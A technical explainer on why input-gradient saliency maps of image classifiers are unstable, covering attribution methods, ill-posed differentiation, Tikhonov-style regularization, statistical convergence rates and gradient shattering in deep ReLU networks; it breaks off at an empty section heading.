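# Why the Input Gradients of Neural Networks Are Unstable, and What Regularization Buys Interpretability

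## Input gradients as explanations, and the ways they can be unstable

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, called a *logit*, for each class it can recognise, such as gazelle, fireboat or golf ball. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To turn logits into probabilities, the network applies *softmax*, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The *input gradient* is the vector of partial derivatives of one class's logit with respect to every pixel value, at a particular image. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel value alone changes slightly.

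The idea of treating this vector as an explanation comes from linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended the idea to deep networks. Close to a given image x₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + ∇S(x₀)·(x − x₀), so the gradient supplies the weights of the linear function that best fits the score there. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The gradients clearly carry some information about where objects are. The paper used them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on class labels, and reached a 46.4% error in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on object locations.

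A network with two inputs is enough to show how the calculation goes and where it becomes delicate. Most image networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take the score

S(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At (0.51, 0.50), the difference x₂ − x₁ is negative, so only the term x₁ + x₂ is active. The score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the two inputs matter equally. Swapping the two values to get (0.50, 0.51) makes both terms active, so the score is 1.01 + 0.03 = 1.04 and the gradient is (1, 1) + 3·(−1, 1) = (−2, 4). The score has hardly changed, but the first component of the gradient is now negative and the second is twice as large in magnitude as the first. The score has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient doesn't exist. The linear approximation from either point is accurate only up to this kink.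 From (0.51, 0.50), it gives an increase of 0.1 in the score when x₂ rises by 0.1, but the actual increase is 0.37.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ (often a black image) to the actual input x, and then multiplies by the distance travelled:

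IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with x′ = 0, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′). However, they depend on the reference x′. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this for the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the reference (0, 0) gives ½ to each feature, while the reference (1, 0) gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second.

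### From gradient to saliency map

The gradient for a colour photograph has three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. A *saliency map* reduces these to one importance score per pixel and shows the scores as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three absolute values as the score. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) describes adding up the three absolute values instead. The two rules can rank pixels differently. For example, a pixel with derivatives (3, 0, 0) ranks above one with (2, 2, 2) under the first rule and below it under the second.

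Dropping the gradient's sign is the more serious choice. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that it gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper suggested that this is because the derivative for a dark ball on a bright background has the opposite sign to that for a bright ball on a dark one, though both are balls. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative. Taking absolute values can also hide a change in the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Integrated Gradients maps still looked much like the originals, but when the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost at once.

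A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, so on a linear brightness scale everything else looks black. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) measured this on a photograph of a fireboat, using Integrated Gradients. The unclipped picture showed roughly the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. To cover 75% of the positive attribution, a viewer would have to see pixels 25 times fainter than the brightest one. Clipping all values above the 99th percentile cut that ratio to 5 and made those pixels visible, but it also made the top 1% of pixels look alike. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that if each map gets its own scale, the strongest pixel in every map has the same shade, even where the underlying magnitudes differ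 drastically.

Some methods, including Integrated Gradients with a black reference, also multiply the gradients by the pixel values. This tends to make the map look sharper, but the sharpness may come from the image. An edge in the image can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there, and a black pixel coded as 0 will always get a score of 0, even in a picture of a black ball. Comparing two methods by eye is therefore risky unless both maps went through the same display steps. It is safer to measure the attribution scores directly than the displayed maps.

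### Four complaints about "noise"

People who call input gradients noisy may mean any of four things, and curing one need not cure the others.

*Graininess* is the degree to which neighbouring pixels in a single map get different scores, which makes the map look like static. Total variation, the sum of absolute differences between adjacent pixels, measures graininess once the maps share a common scale. Graininess alone does not show instability. For example, a linear classifier whose weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel has a grainy gradient, but that gradient is the same for every image and describes the model exactly.

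The two-input network showed *change between nearby inputs* at its kink. Smilkov and colleagues looked for it in a real classifier by moving gradually from a photograph to a copy with random noise too faint for a human to notice. The classifier gave the right answer throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. To compare whole maps, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, proposed measuring the rank correlation between the maps before and after the change, and the share of the top *k* pixels that stay in the top *k*. On 512 ImageNet photographs, moving every pixel value 8 units up or down at random left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place on average, for both raw gradients and Integrated Gradients. These random changes disturbed the maps locally but left their overall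 shape largely intact.

Deliberately chosen changes to the input have a larger effect. Ghorbani et al. searched for small perturbations that changed the map but not the prediction, and in one case shifted the highlighted region from a truck to the cloud above it. To a first approximation, the gradient changes by Hδ, where δ is the change in the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the map's stability depends on curvature. In a ReLU network, H is zero except at the kinks, where the gradient jumps. The attack therefore had to replace the ReLU with a smooth version so that the search had a gradient to follow. A stricter standard, Lipschitz stability, requires that the change in the map never exceed some fixed multiple of the change in the input. The two-input network fails this standard because its gradient jumps by the same amount however close together the two points are.

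*Adversarial training* uses the same sort of search, but aims it at the prediction instead of the map. Each training step looks for the small change to the image, within a set size limit, that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the altered image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that models trained this way often have sharper and sparser gradients. But adversarial training produces a different model, so the cleaner map is no evidence of what the ordinary model's noisy map meant.

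Detecting *change between retrained copies* requires more than one model. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a standard network on the same ten-class data, varying only the random starting weights and batch order. The copies all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image, Woerl et al. divided the size of the map averaged across copies by the size of the standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means the standard deviation is larger than the average map. Raw gradients scored between 0.44 and 0.59 over three architectures and two datasets, and Integrated Gradients between 0.58 and 0.74. The ratio does not separate harmless speckle from a shift of the highlighted region, so they also inspected the maps and found cases where a single model's map had almost no overlap with the average.

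The starting weights more plausibly affect the noise by influencing which of many adequate solutions training reaches than by leaving a residue in the gradients. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that gradients before and after training were uncorrelated and that the later ones were at least ten times larger, which is evidence against a residue. Batch order also influences the solution, since copies that shared their starting weights still differed.

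How much this instability matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) observes that someone debugging a particular model wants to see that model's peculiarities. Those peculiarities are a problem for someone who is using a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) had this second kind of goal, and used gradients to pick molecular features linked to heat stress in corals. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the selections overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.30 even between runs with the same starting weights, and the study concluded that the lists could not serve as biomarkers. With thirteen samples, any method would probably have been quite unstable.

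Gradients can also *change between models that give the same predictions*. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same, but every logit's gradient shifts by ∇g. Suppose the score S above is one logit of a two-class model. Adding 5x₁ to both logits changes the gradient of S at (0.51, 0.50) from (1, 1) to (6, 1) without changing any prediction. This is consistent with Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's observation that networks with identical outputs have identical gradients, because the two models here have the same probabilities but different logits.

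To measure this effect, one would compare the logit gradients of two models whose probabilities agree across a test set. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids the effect, because g cancels, and so does the gradient of a probability. However, Woerl and colleagues show that the probability gradient, ∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ), where z denotes logits and p probabilities, shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain. Many saliency methods therefore use single logits and accept the ambiguity. The argument proves that logit gradients could be arbitrary, but in ordinary trained networks they are visibly structured, which Srinivas and Fleuret themselves treat as a puzzle to explain.

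### Does the noise mean anything?

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, became popular because it makes the maps look cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the grainy appearance of the raw maps. The scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides, in which case the grainy map is accurate and smoothing it removes information. The raw gradient might instead be a poor measure of importance, as it is for a saturated feature. They conjectured a third explanation, that the derivative fluctuates at small scales and the speckle comes from "essentially meaningless local variations". They offered the single-pixel experiment as support and called for further evidence.

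The single-pixel experiment cannot show whether the gradient map is wrong, because a map can fluctuate and still be exact. Ghorbani and colleagues note that in their own attacks, the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the two maps differ because the network responds differently at those two points.

Legibility, stability and faithfulness are different properties of a map. A map is *legible* if people recognise relevant structure in it. It is *stable* if it changes little under a specified change to the input, the training run or the training data. It is *faithful* if it agrees with what the model does, though this means little unless the test or target is specified. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the backward pass, produced maps that were legible and very stable but revealed next to nothing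 about what the network had learned. They were the sharpest in the SmoothGrad comparison, and in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* they stayed the same when the experimenters destroyed the network's learned weights. The linear classifier with alternating weights has a map that is faithful and stable but illegible.

Stability and faithfulness can even conflict. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* finds that heavier smoothing makes maps more stable under the randomness of training but moves them further from the model's plain gradient. Whether moving away from the plain gradient is a loss depends on whether it was the right thing to estimate. For the two-input network at (0.51, 0.50), the plain gradient is exact for an infinitesimal change but off by a factor of nearly four for a change of 0.1.

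## Why differentiation amplifies small errors, and what regularization does about it

Differentiation magnifies small errors in any function, not only in those that neural networks compute. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

On a plot from 0 to 1, the function y = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) looks like the straight line y = x, since the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01. But its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, while the line has a slope of 1 throughout. Differentiating a sine wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, and here 0.01 × 1000 = 10. A ripple with a hundredth of the amplitude and a hundred times the frequency would change the slope just as much.

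### Hadamard's conditions

Early in the twentieth century, Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a problem to be *well-posed*: a solution exists for any data, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these is *ill-posed*. Differentiation can be tested against these conditions as the inverse of integration. Differentiating a function f with f(0) = 0 means finding the function u whose integral from 0 to t equals f(t) for every t. If measurement errors make f jump, the first condition fails, because no ordinary function has an integral that jumps.

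The failure of stability is more serious, since it remains even when the errors are smooth. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, adds an error of δ sin(kt/δ) to f. This error never exceeds δ, but its derivative, k cos(kt/δ), reaches k however small δ is. The data can therefore be arbitrarily close to the exact values while the computed derivative is wrong by as much as k, which could be 10 or a million.

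Whether differentiation is stable depends on what "close" means. It would be stable if two functions counted as close only when their derivatives were close too, but Clason points out that this amounts to assuming the derivative has already been measured. Ordinary classifier training compares outputs with labels and does not directly constrain slopes, so it offers closeness only in the weaker sense, which ignores derivatives.

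On a finite grid, differentiation becomes multiplication by a matrix. This is always continuous, so it is not unstable in the strict sense, but it can still multiply small errors by a large factor. The matrix in Bednarski and Roith (2025), *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, subtracts neighbouring values and divides by the grid spacing. With 1,001 points between 0 and 1 and errors of 0.0001 that alternate in sign, the computed slopes are off by 0.2. On a grid ten times finer they would be off by 2, so collecting more closely spaced data of the same quality makes the slopes less accurate.

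### The best step for a finite difference

The simplest protection is to compare values that lie further apart. Suppose the true function is g, each measured value is within δ of the truth, and the second derivative of g never exceeds M in size. The usual estimate of g′(t) is the difference between the measured values at t + h and t, divided by h. It has two sources of error:

- By Taylor's theorem, g(t + h) = g(t) + g′(t)h + ½g″(ξ)h² for some ξ between t and t + h. Even with perfect measurements, the estimate can therefore miss by up to Mh/2.
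- The two measurement errors can have opposite signs, which adds up to 2δ/h.

The total error is at most Mh/2 + 2δ/h. Setting the derivative of this bound with respect to h to zero gives M/2 = 2δ/h², so the best step is h = 2√(δ/M) and the bound there is 2√(δM). With δ = 0.0001 and M = 1, the best step is 0.02 and the error is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A step ten times shorter or ten times longer raises the bound to 0.101.

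Because of the square root, making the slope ten times more accurate takes measurements that are a hundred times more accurate. The formula also needs both δ and M. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure that does not need M. It combines measured values at t, t + h and t + 4h into a number that would be zero for a straight line, and compares that number with δ, which it still needs as an input. If noise could account for most of the number, the procedure lengthens the step, and if curvature clearly dominates, it shortens the step.

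Under the formula, the best step length depends on whether the ripple is measurement error or part of the function, which we can't tell from the numbers alone. If it is error, the true function is the line, so δ = 0.01 and M = 0, and longer steps are better. If it is part of the function, then δ = 0 and M = 10,000, and the step should be as short as possible.

### Learning a slope from examples

So far the errors have had a known maximum. When someone has to learn a function from examples, the errors come from random scatter in the labels and from gaps between the examples, and there is a limit to how fast they can shrink as the examples accumulate. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, worked out this limit for a function of d inputs with p degrees of smoothness, estimated from n random examples. Two degrees of smoothness means roughly that the slope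 exists and changes at a bounded rate. The best error that any method can guarantee at a point shrinks in proportion to n^(−r), where

r = (p − m)/(2p + d),

and m is the order of the derivative: 0 for the function itself and 1 for its slope. The same exponent governs the average error over a whole region, as Stone showed in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*.

With two degrees of smoothness and one input, the error from n examples shrinks as n^(−2/5) for the function and as n^(−1/5) for the slope. Leaving constants aside, 100,000 examples give an error of order 0.01 for the function and 0.1 for the slope. Halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples for the function and 32 times as many for the slope. Reducing the slope's error to 0.01 would take ten billion examples.

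Good predictions therefore don't guarantee good gradients. A slope error of 0.1 is the best case, reached by a method designed for this kind of function. A fitted curve with the ripple would match that method's prediction accuracy, with errors of at most 0.01, but its slope errors would be up to 10.

Errors shrink more slowly with sample size when there are more inputs. With ten inputs, the exponents fall to 1/7 and 1/14, and 100,000 examples give errors of order 0.19 and 0.44. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the exponents are practically zero. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Since the rates are optimal, improving on them requires assuming more about the function than smoothness. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) lists several such assumptions, for example that the function is a sum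 of functions of one input each, or depends on the inputs only through a single weighted sum. Image classifiers do predict well, so real images and labels must have considerable structure of some kind. Their accuracy doesn't establish how much that structure helps with the gradient, because a network can use it to predict well without getting the slopes right in every direction.

### Filtering out the unstable part

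*Regularization* means replacing an unstable problem with a nearby stable one and accepting some bias in return. To see how it works for differentiation, it helps to split the functions into waves. On the interval from 0 to 1, integration turns the wave cos((n − ½)πt) into the wave sin((n − ½)πt) and multiplies its height by

sₙ = 2/((2n − 1)π).

These multipliers are the *singular values* of integration. They shrink as n grows, so integration flattens fast waves. Differentiation undoes this by dividing the nth wave in the data by sₙ, and it divides any noise in that wave by the same small number.

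*Tikhonov regularization*, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, limits the damage with a penalty. It doesn't look for the u whose integral matches the data exactly, but for the u that minimises

(squared mismatch between the integral of u and the data) + α × (squared size of u).

The solution multiplies the nth wave by sₙ/(sₙ² + α), where exact inversion would multiply it by 1/sₙ. The two factors are nearly equal when sₙ² is much larger than α, but the penalised factor is much smaller than 1/sₙ when sₙ² is much smaller than α. The table shows the effect for α = 0.001.

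| Wave n | Exact inversion multiplies by | Tikhonov multiplies by | Share of the true wave that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 29.8 | 15.8 | 53% |
| 100 | 313 | 3.2 | 1% |

The Tikhonov factor is at most 1/(2√α), here 15.8, so no wave in the noise can grow by more than that factor. Other methods filter the waves differently. Truncated singular value decomposition with the same α keeps the first ten waves in full and discards the rest. Landweber iteration starts from zero and improves the fit step by step. It recovers slow waves before fast ones, so stopping it early has a similar effect to using a large α.

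Clason splits the error of any such method into the *data error*, which is the noise that gets through the filter, and the *approximation error*, which is the part of the true solution that the filter removes. As α goes to zero, the data error grows without limit and the approximation error vanishes. In statistical terms, a larger α lowers variance but increases bias. Without assumptions about the solution, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and no method can have an error bound that holds for every case. If the derivative itself has a derivative of size at most ρ, the worst-case error of the best methods is of order √(δρ), the same square root as for the finite difference, with ρ in place of M.

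Averaging the function over a window before differentiating has much the same effect. Bednarski and Roith define the *convolution* of a function f with a kernel g as ∫ g(y) f(x − y) dy. If g is positive and its integral is 1, this is a weighted average of the values of f around x. It makes no difference whether one averages the function and then differentiates, or differentiates first and then averages the derivatives. A Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ, the smoothing width, shrinks a wave of frequency ω by the factor exp(−σ²ω²/2). For the ripple, a smoothing width of 0.001 leaves the derivative swinging between about −5 and 7, and a width of 0.003 narrows this to between 0.89 and 1.11. (SmoothGrad is a convolution of this sort, carried out over the space of input images.)

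The bias from smoothing is easiest to see at a kink, like those in a ReLU network. The function |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. After Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation σ, the slope at a distance σ to the right of the kink is 0.68, because the average includes slopes of −1 from the left side. If the kink is real, smoothing has introduced an error of 0.32 in the slope at that point.

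### A local average with a known blur

The geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert handled the same tradeoff in a way that suits explanations well. Suppose each measurement yᵢ is a weighted average of an unknown function u, ∫ kᵢ(s)u(s) ds, plus noise. To estimate u at a point t₀, they combine the measurements into a sum Σaᵢyᵢ, which equals ∫ A(s)u(s) ds plus noise, where A = Σaᵢkᵢ. They choose the coefficients aᵢ so that A integrates to 1 and is concentrated as tightly around t₀ as possible without making the noise in the sum too large. The result is a noisy average of u around t₀, and A gives the exact weights of that average.

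The finite difference (g(t + h) − g(t))/h is exactly the average of g′ between t and t + h. The term Mh/2 in the error bound only bounds the gap between this average and the slope at t, so it drops out when the average is the target. With δ = 0.0001 and h = 0.02, the measurements determine the average slope over the step to within 0.01, whatever the curvature.

Some features of the unknown leave no trace in the data at all, and no choice of coefficients can bring them back. A pair of equations that Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026) use in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* makes the point:

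x₁ + x₂ = 2 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 4.

The second equation repeats the first, so (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly. Tikhonov regularization with a very small α returns almost exactly (1, 1), the smallest solution. If the penalty measured the distance from (3, 0) instead of from zero, the answer would be close to (2.5, −0.5). The data determine only the sum of the two unknowns, so the penalty determines their difference. Both answers are stable, so stability is no reason to prefer either. Penalties on a network's weights can likewise determine what the data leave undetermined in directions along which the training images never vary, and assumptions about what images look like can do the same when people synthesise pictures from a network.

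### Choosing how much to smooth

If the noise level δ is known, the *discrepancy principle* chooses the largest α that keeps the mismatch with the data at or below a threshold slightly above δ. Fitting the data more closely than δ is pointless, because even the true solution, put through the forward calculation, differs from the noisy data by that much. If the data as a whole are no larger than the threshold, the rule returns zero, as Clason notes.

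δ is often unknown, and several popular rules choose α from the data alone. The L-curve criterion, for instance, selects an α that makes neither the mismatch nor the size of the solution too large. In 1985 the mathematician Bakushinskii proved that no such rule can guarantee convergence to the right answer for every possible error as the noise vanishes. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) states the result as an equivalence: a method that uses only the data and always converges exists if and only if the inverse is continuous, which means the problem was already stable.

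The ripple shows why no rule that works from the data alone can always converge. The data x + 0.01 sin(1000x) might be exact, so such a rule would have to return their derivative, which swings between −9 and 11. The same is true each time the ripple is made ten times lower and ten times faster, because the derivative keeps the same swing. But this sequence might also be measurements of the line y = x with steadily shrinking errors, in which case the answers would have to approach 1. Because the data are identical in both cases and only the noise level differs, the rule can't meet both requirements.

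The theorem covers the worst case. Its proof relies on errors that could themselves be exact data, as the ripple could. Clason notes that random errors are usually too rough for that, so rules based on the data alone often work in practice. *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) explains that the guarantees for these rules therefore rely on assumptions about the kind of error. Repeating the measurement is also a way around the theorem. According to *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018), averaging the measurements and estimating the noise level from their scatter achieves the best possible rate with high probability as the number of measurements grows.

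In machine learning, "regularization" usually has a looser meaning, such as penalizing large weights with a strength the developer picks by trial. Leonov and Lukyanenko argue that this isn't regularization in Tikhonov's sense, because the penalty's strength doesn't depend on the noise level. They tested this on the pair of equations above, adding small random errors to the coefficients and training networks to output the matrix that solves the system. Networks trained on the exact solutions of 50,000 perturbed systems performed unacceptably, even with weight penalties or extra noisy examples. Networks trained on solutions filtered according to the noise level did almost as well as the filter itself. The experiment is very small, and the guarantee that ordinary penalties lack is again about the worst case.

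A network can meet the classical definition if its design takes the noise into account. Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Shallow Neural Network Yields Regularization for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, start with a narrow network and add neurons until its mismatch with the data falls to just above δ. The width then serves the same purpose as α, since a wider network can represent more but also lets more noise into the solution. They prove that the solution converges to the true one as δ goes to zero, provided that the equation has only one solution and that it is simple enough for such networks to approximate. Both papers study networks that solve inverse problems, not the gradient of a trained classifier, and the theory does not automatically carry over to that case.

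### What counts as noise in a trained network

The discussion above assumed that the function values being differentiated were inaccurate. With a trained network, the user has the function itself, and backpropagation computes its gradient exactly, apart from rounding error, so there is no δ. Regularizing input gradients therefore makes sense only if they differ from some other quantity that the attribution is meant to estimate. There are three possibilities for that quantity.

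The exact derivative at a point needs no regularization. If someone wants to know how the logit responds to an infinitesimal change in each pixel of a particular image, the raw gradient is the complete answer, and smoothing can only add bias. The gradient may change sharply between neighbouring images, but this doesn't violate Hadamard's stability condition, which concerns small changes to the function, because here the function is fixed. An attacker searching for small changes to the image that alter the prediction may want exactly this gradient, including its sharp variations.

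**The model's response to changes of a given size.** An average of the gradient is the right measure here, although the raw gradient contains no errors. When x₂ rises by 0.1 from (0.51, 0.50) in the two-input network of the previous section, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 for the first 0.01 and 4 for the remaining 0.09. Its average is 3.7, which is exactly the increase in the score (0.37) divided by the step. The ripple function's average rate of increase also depends on the step size. Starting from x = 0, it is correctly given as 10.98 for a step of 0.0001 and 0.95 for a step of 0.1.

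Because the width of the average is part of the question, the choice no longer depends on any noise level, and Bakushinskii's theorem doesn't apply. The user still has to specify the kind of change to average over. A Gaussian average over images describes what happens when every pixel changes independently by a random amount. Real changes to a scene, such as an object moving or the light fading, change many pixels together, and the model may respond to them differently. As with Backus and Gilbert, the average is informative as long as it comes with a statement of what it averages over. If the user chose the smoothing width because the map looked good, they settled on the question only after seeing the result.

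A doctor who wants to know which features of a scan go with a disease is using the model only to estimate how the probability of the disease, given the scan, changes with each feature. Estimating this slope is ill-posed in the full sense. The training set is finite, the labels contain errors, and Stone's rates limit how well any method can recover the slope. Hadamard's instability appears in practice when retrained copies of a network agree closely in accuracy but much less in their gradients. The slope may also not be unique, because natural images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel arrays, and the data provide little information about slopes in directions that lead out of it.

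Even for this target, the textbook remedies only partly apply. The "noise" is the difference between the function the network has learned and the true relation, and its size is unknown. Retraining the network several times is not equivalent to repeating a measurement, because the copies usually share their training data and architecture. The scatter between them shows the error that comes from the randomness of training but misses any error the copies share.

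Smoothing removes only errors that vary quickly from one input to the next. Suppose the true relation is y = x, but a network has learned y = 1.2x because some background feature in the training images was correlated with x. The slope is too high by 0.2 everywhere, so a Gaussian average of any width still gives 1.2, and the lack of fluctuation can make this wrong value look reliable.

In the theory, smoothness describes how the function changes as the whole input moves. It is unrelated to whether neighbouring pixels in one saliency map have similar scores. For the linear classifier with alternating weights, averaging over noisy images leaves the graininess unchanged. Blurring the map across neighbouring pixels would remove the graininess, along with all the map's information about the classifier.

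## Where the irregularity comes from: depth, activation functions and shared features

Part of the irregularity is there before a network has learned anything. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* with a randomly initialized network that takes one number, returns one number and has 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. They used no dataset or loss, so any irregularity must come from the network itself. If all the units were linear, the derivative would be the same at every point.

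With one hidden layer, the output is a sum of terms wᵢ·ReLU(x − bᵢ), and unit i switches on when x passes its threshold bᵢ. The derivative at x is the sum of the weights wᵢ of the units that are on. As x increases, each threshold it passes adds another random weight to the sum, so the derivative follows a random walk. Its plot looks like *brown noise*, the jagged track of Brownian motion, and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the derivative converges to Brownian motion as the layer gets wider. Neighbouring values stay close because they share most of their terms. If 100 units are on at one point, and those plus ten more are on at another, the two derivatives correlate at √(100/110), or about 0.95, over random draws of the weights.

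At 24 layers, the plot looks like *white noise*, in which each value is unrelated to the next, although neighbouring points are only 0.016 apart. This loss of correlation as depth increases is called *gradient shattering*. The plot for a 50-layer *residual network*, in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, falls between the two kinds of noise.

### Counting the paths that two inputs share

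The proof counts paths through the network. A *path* consists of one unit from each layer, and it is active if all of its units are on. By the chain rule, the derivative is the sum of the weight products along all active paths. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so the products along two different paths are uncorrelated, even if the paths differ in only one weight. The covariance between the derivatives at two inputs therefore depends only on how many paths are active for both.

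Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the two inputs are "typical", meaning that in every layer each input turns on half the units and a quarter of the units are on for both, as expected if each unit turned on independently with probability one half. The network has L layers of N units each, and its weights have variance 2/N, a standard choice that keeps the gradient at the same scale from layer to layer.

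- One input has (N/2)^L active paths. Each has variance (2/N)^L, so the derivative has variance 1.
- The two inputs share (N/4)^L active paths, so the covariance is (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

With two layers of 200 units, each input has 10,000 active paths and shares 2,500 of them with the other, so the correlation is ¼, and each additional layer halves it.

In a residual network, the skip connection gives every layer an extra path that is active for all inputs. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + ½, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L. This decay is slower than without skip connections, but still exponential.

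*Batch normalization* changes the rate much more. It rescales the values entering each layer's ReLUs to a standard spread over a batch of inputs. The running total on the skip connection grows with depth while each layer's rescaled contribution stays the same size, so later layers have proportionally less effect. The lth layer multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/l and the covariance by about 1 + 1/(2l). Over L layers, the variance grows like L and the covariance like √L, so the correlation falls only as 1/√L. Designers sometimes also shrink each layer's contribution by a factor β between 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a correlation of order 1/(β√L) in very deep networks.

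| Network | Correlation | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual | (3/4)^L | 0.06 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | of order 1/√L | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | of order 1/(β√L) | 0.96 | 0.7 |

The values 0.1 and 0.7 for 100 layers are the paper's predictions. The 0.7, for β = 0.1, comes from multiplying all the layers' factors together. The short formula would give 1 instead, because it holds only when L is much larger than 1/β².

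The total amount of nonlinear processing matters more than the number of layers. Balduzzi and colleagues also consider a network that mixes each layer's output with its input in fixed proportions. If the output's share of the squared mixing weights is 1/L, the correlation settles at 1/√e, or about 0.61, however deep the network is. The drawback is that each layer of a very deep network then changes its input only slightly.

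### What the theorem leaves out

The assumption about typical inputs holds on average in networks with batch normalization. Without batch normalization, the share of units that are on for both inputs rises with depth. By layer 50, most units are on for every input or for none, so they either act linearly or contribute nothing. By the same counting argument, correlation in these networks decays more slowly than 1/2^L.

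The assumption also fails for two nearly identical images, the case that matters most for the stability of a saliency map, because they share far more than half of their active units. If they share 99% of them in every layer, the path count gives a correlation of 0.99^L, which is 0.79 for 24 layers and 0.37 for 100. The correlation still falls with depth, but how fast depends on how many units switch between the two images, which the theorem doesn't specify.

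Shattering explains little of the graininess in gradient maps. In a fully connected network with random weights, the derivatives for two neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated at any depth, because paths from different pixels begin with different weights. Even a single random layer gives a map that looks like static. Adding depth makes the static change from one input to the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They took 256 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and measured how many different directions the input gradients spread over. The measure is 1 if all the gradients are parallel and grows as they diverge. Relative to pure noise, it rose much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones. In the residual networks, the gradients for similar images still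 visibly resembled each other at 50 layers.

All these results are for random weights. Shattering is expected to lessen during training, but "The Shattered Gradients Problem" leaves its effect on training as an open problem. The paper does report that removing shattering at the start helps. Its method pairs each ReLU(x) with a ReLU(−x) and gives the two opposite weights. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the whole network is linear at first and its derivative is constant. The network becomes nonlinear only as training moves the paired weights apart. On CIFAR-10, plain networks with this start learned about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers, while an ordinary plain network of that depth did worse than the 40% accuracy of a linear model. This supports the view that shattering obstructs learning, but any irregularity in the final gradient of such a network would have to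 come from training.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) found that depth hardly changed how quickly high spatial frequencies die away in the gradient maps of trained, shallow convolutional networks. This doesn't contradict the work on shattering, because the paper measured graininess within a map, but it does make shattering a poor explanation for the speckle people see in trained classifiers.

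### Random starts and batch order

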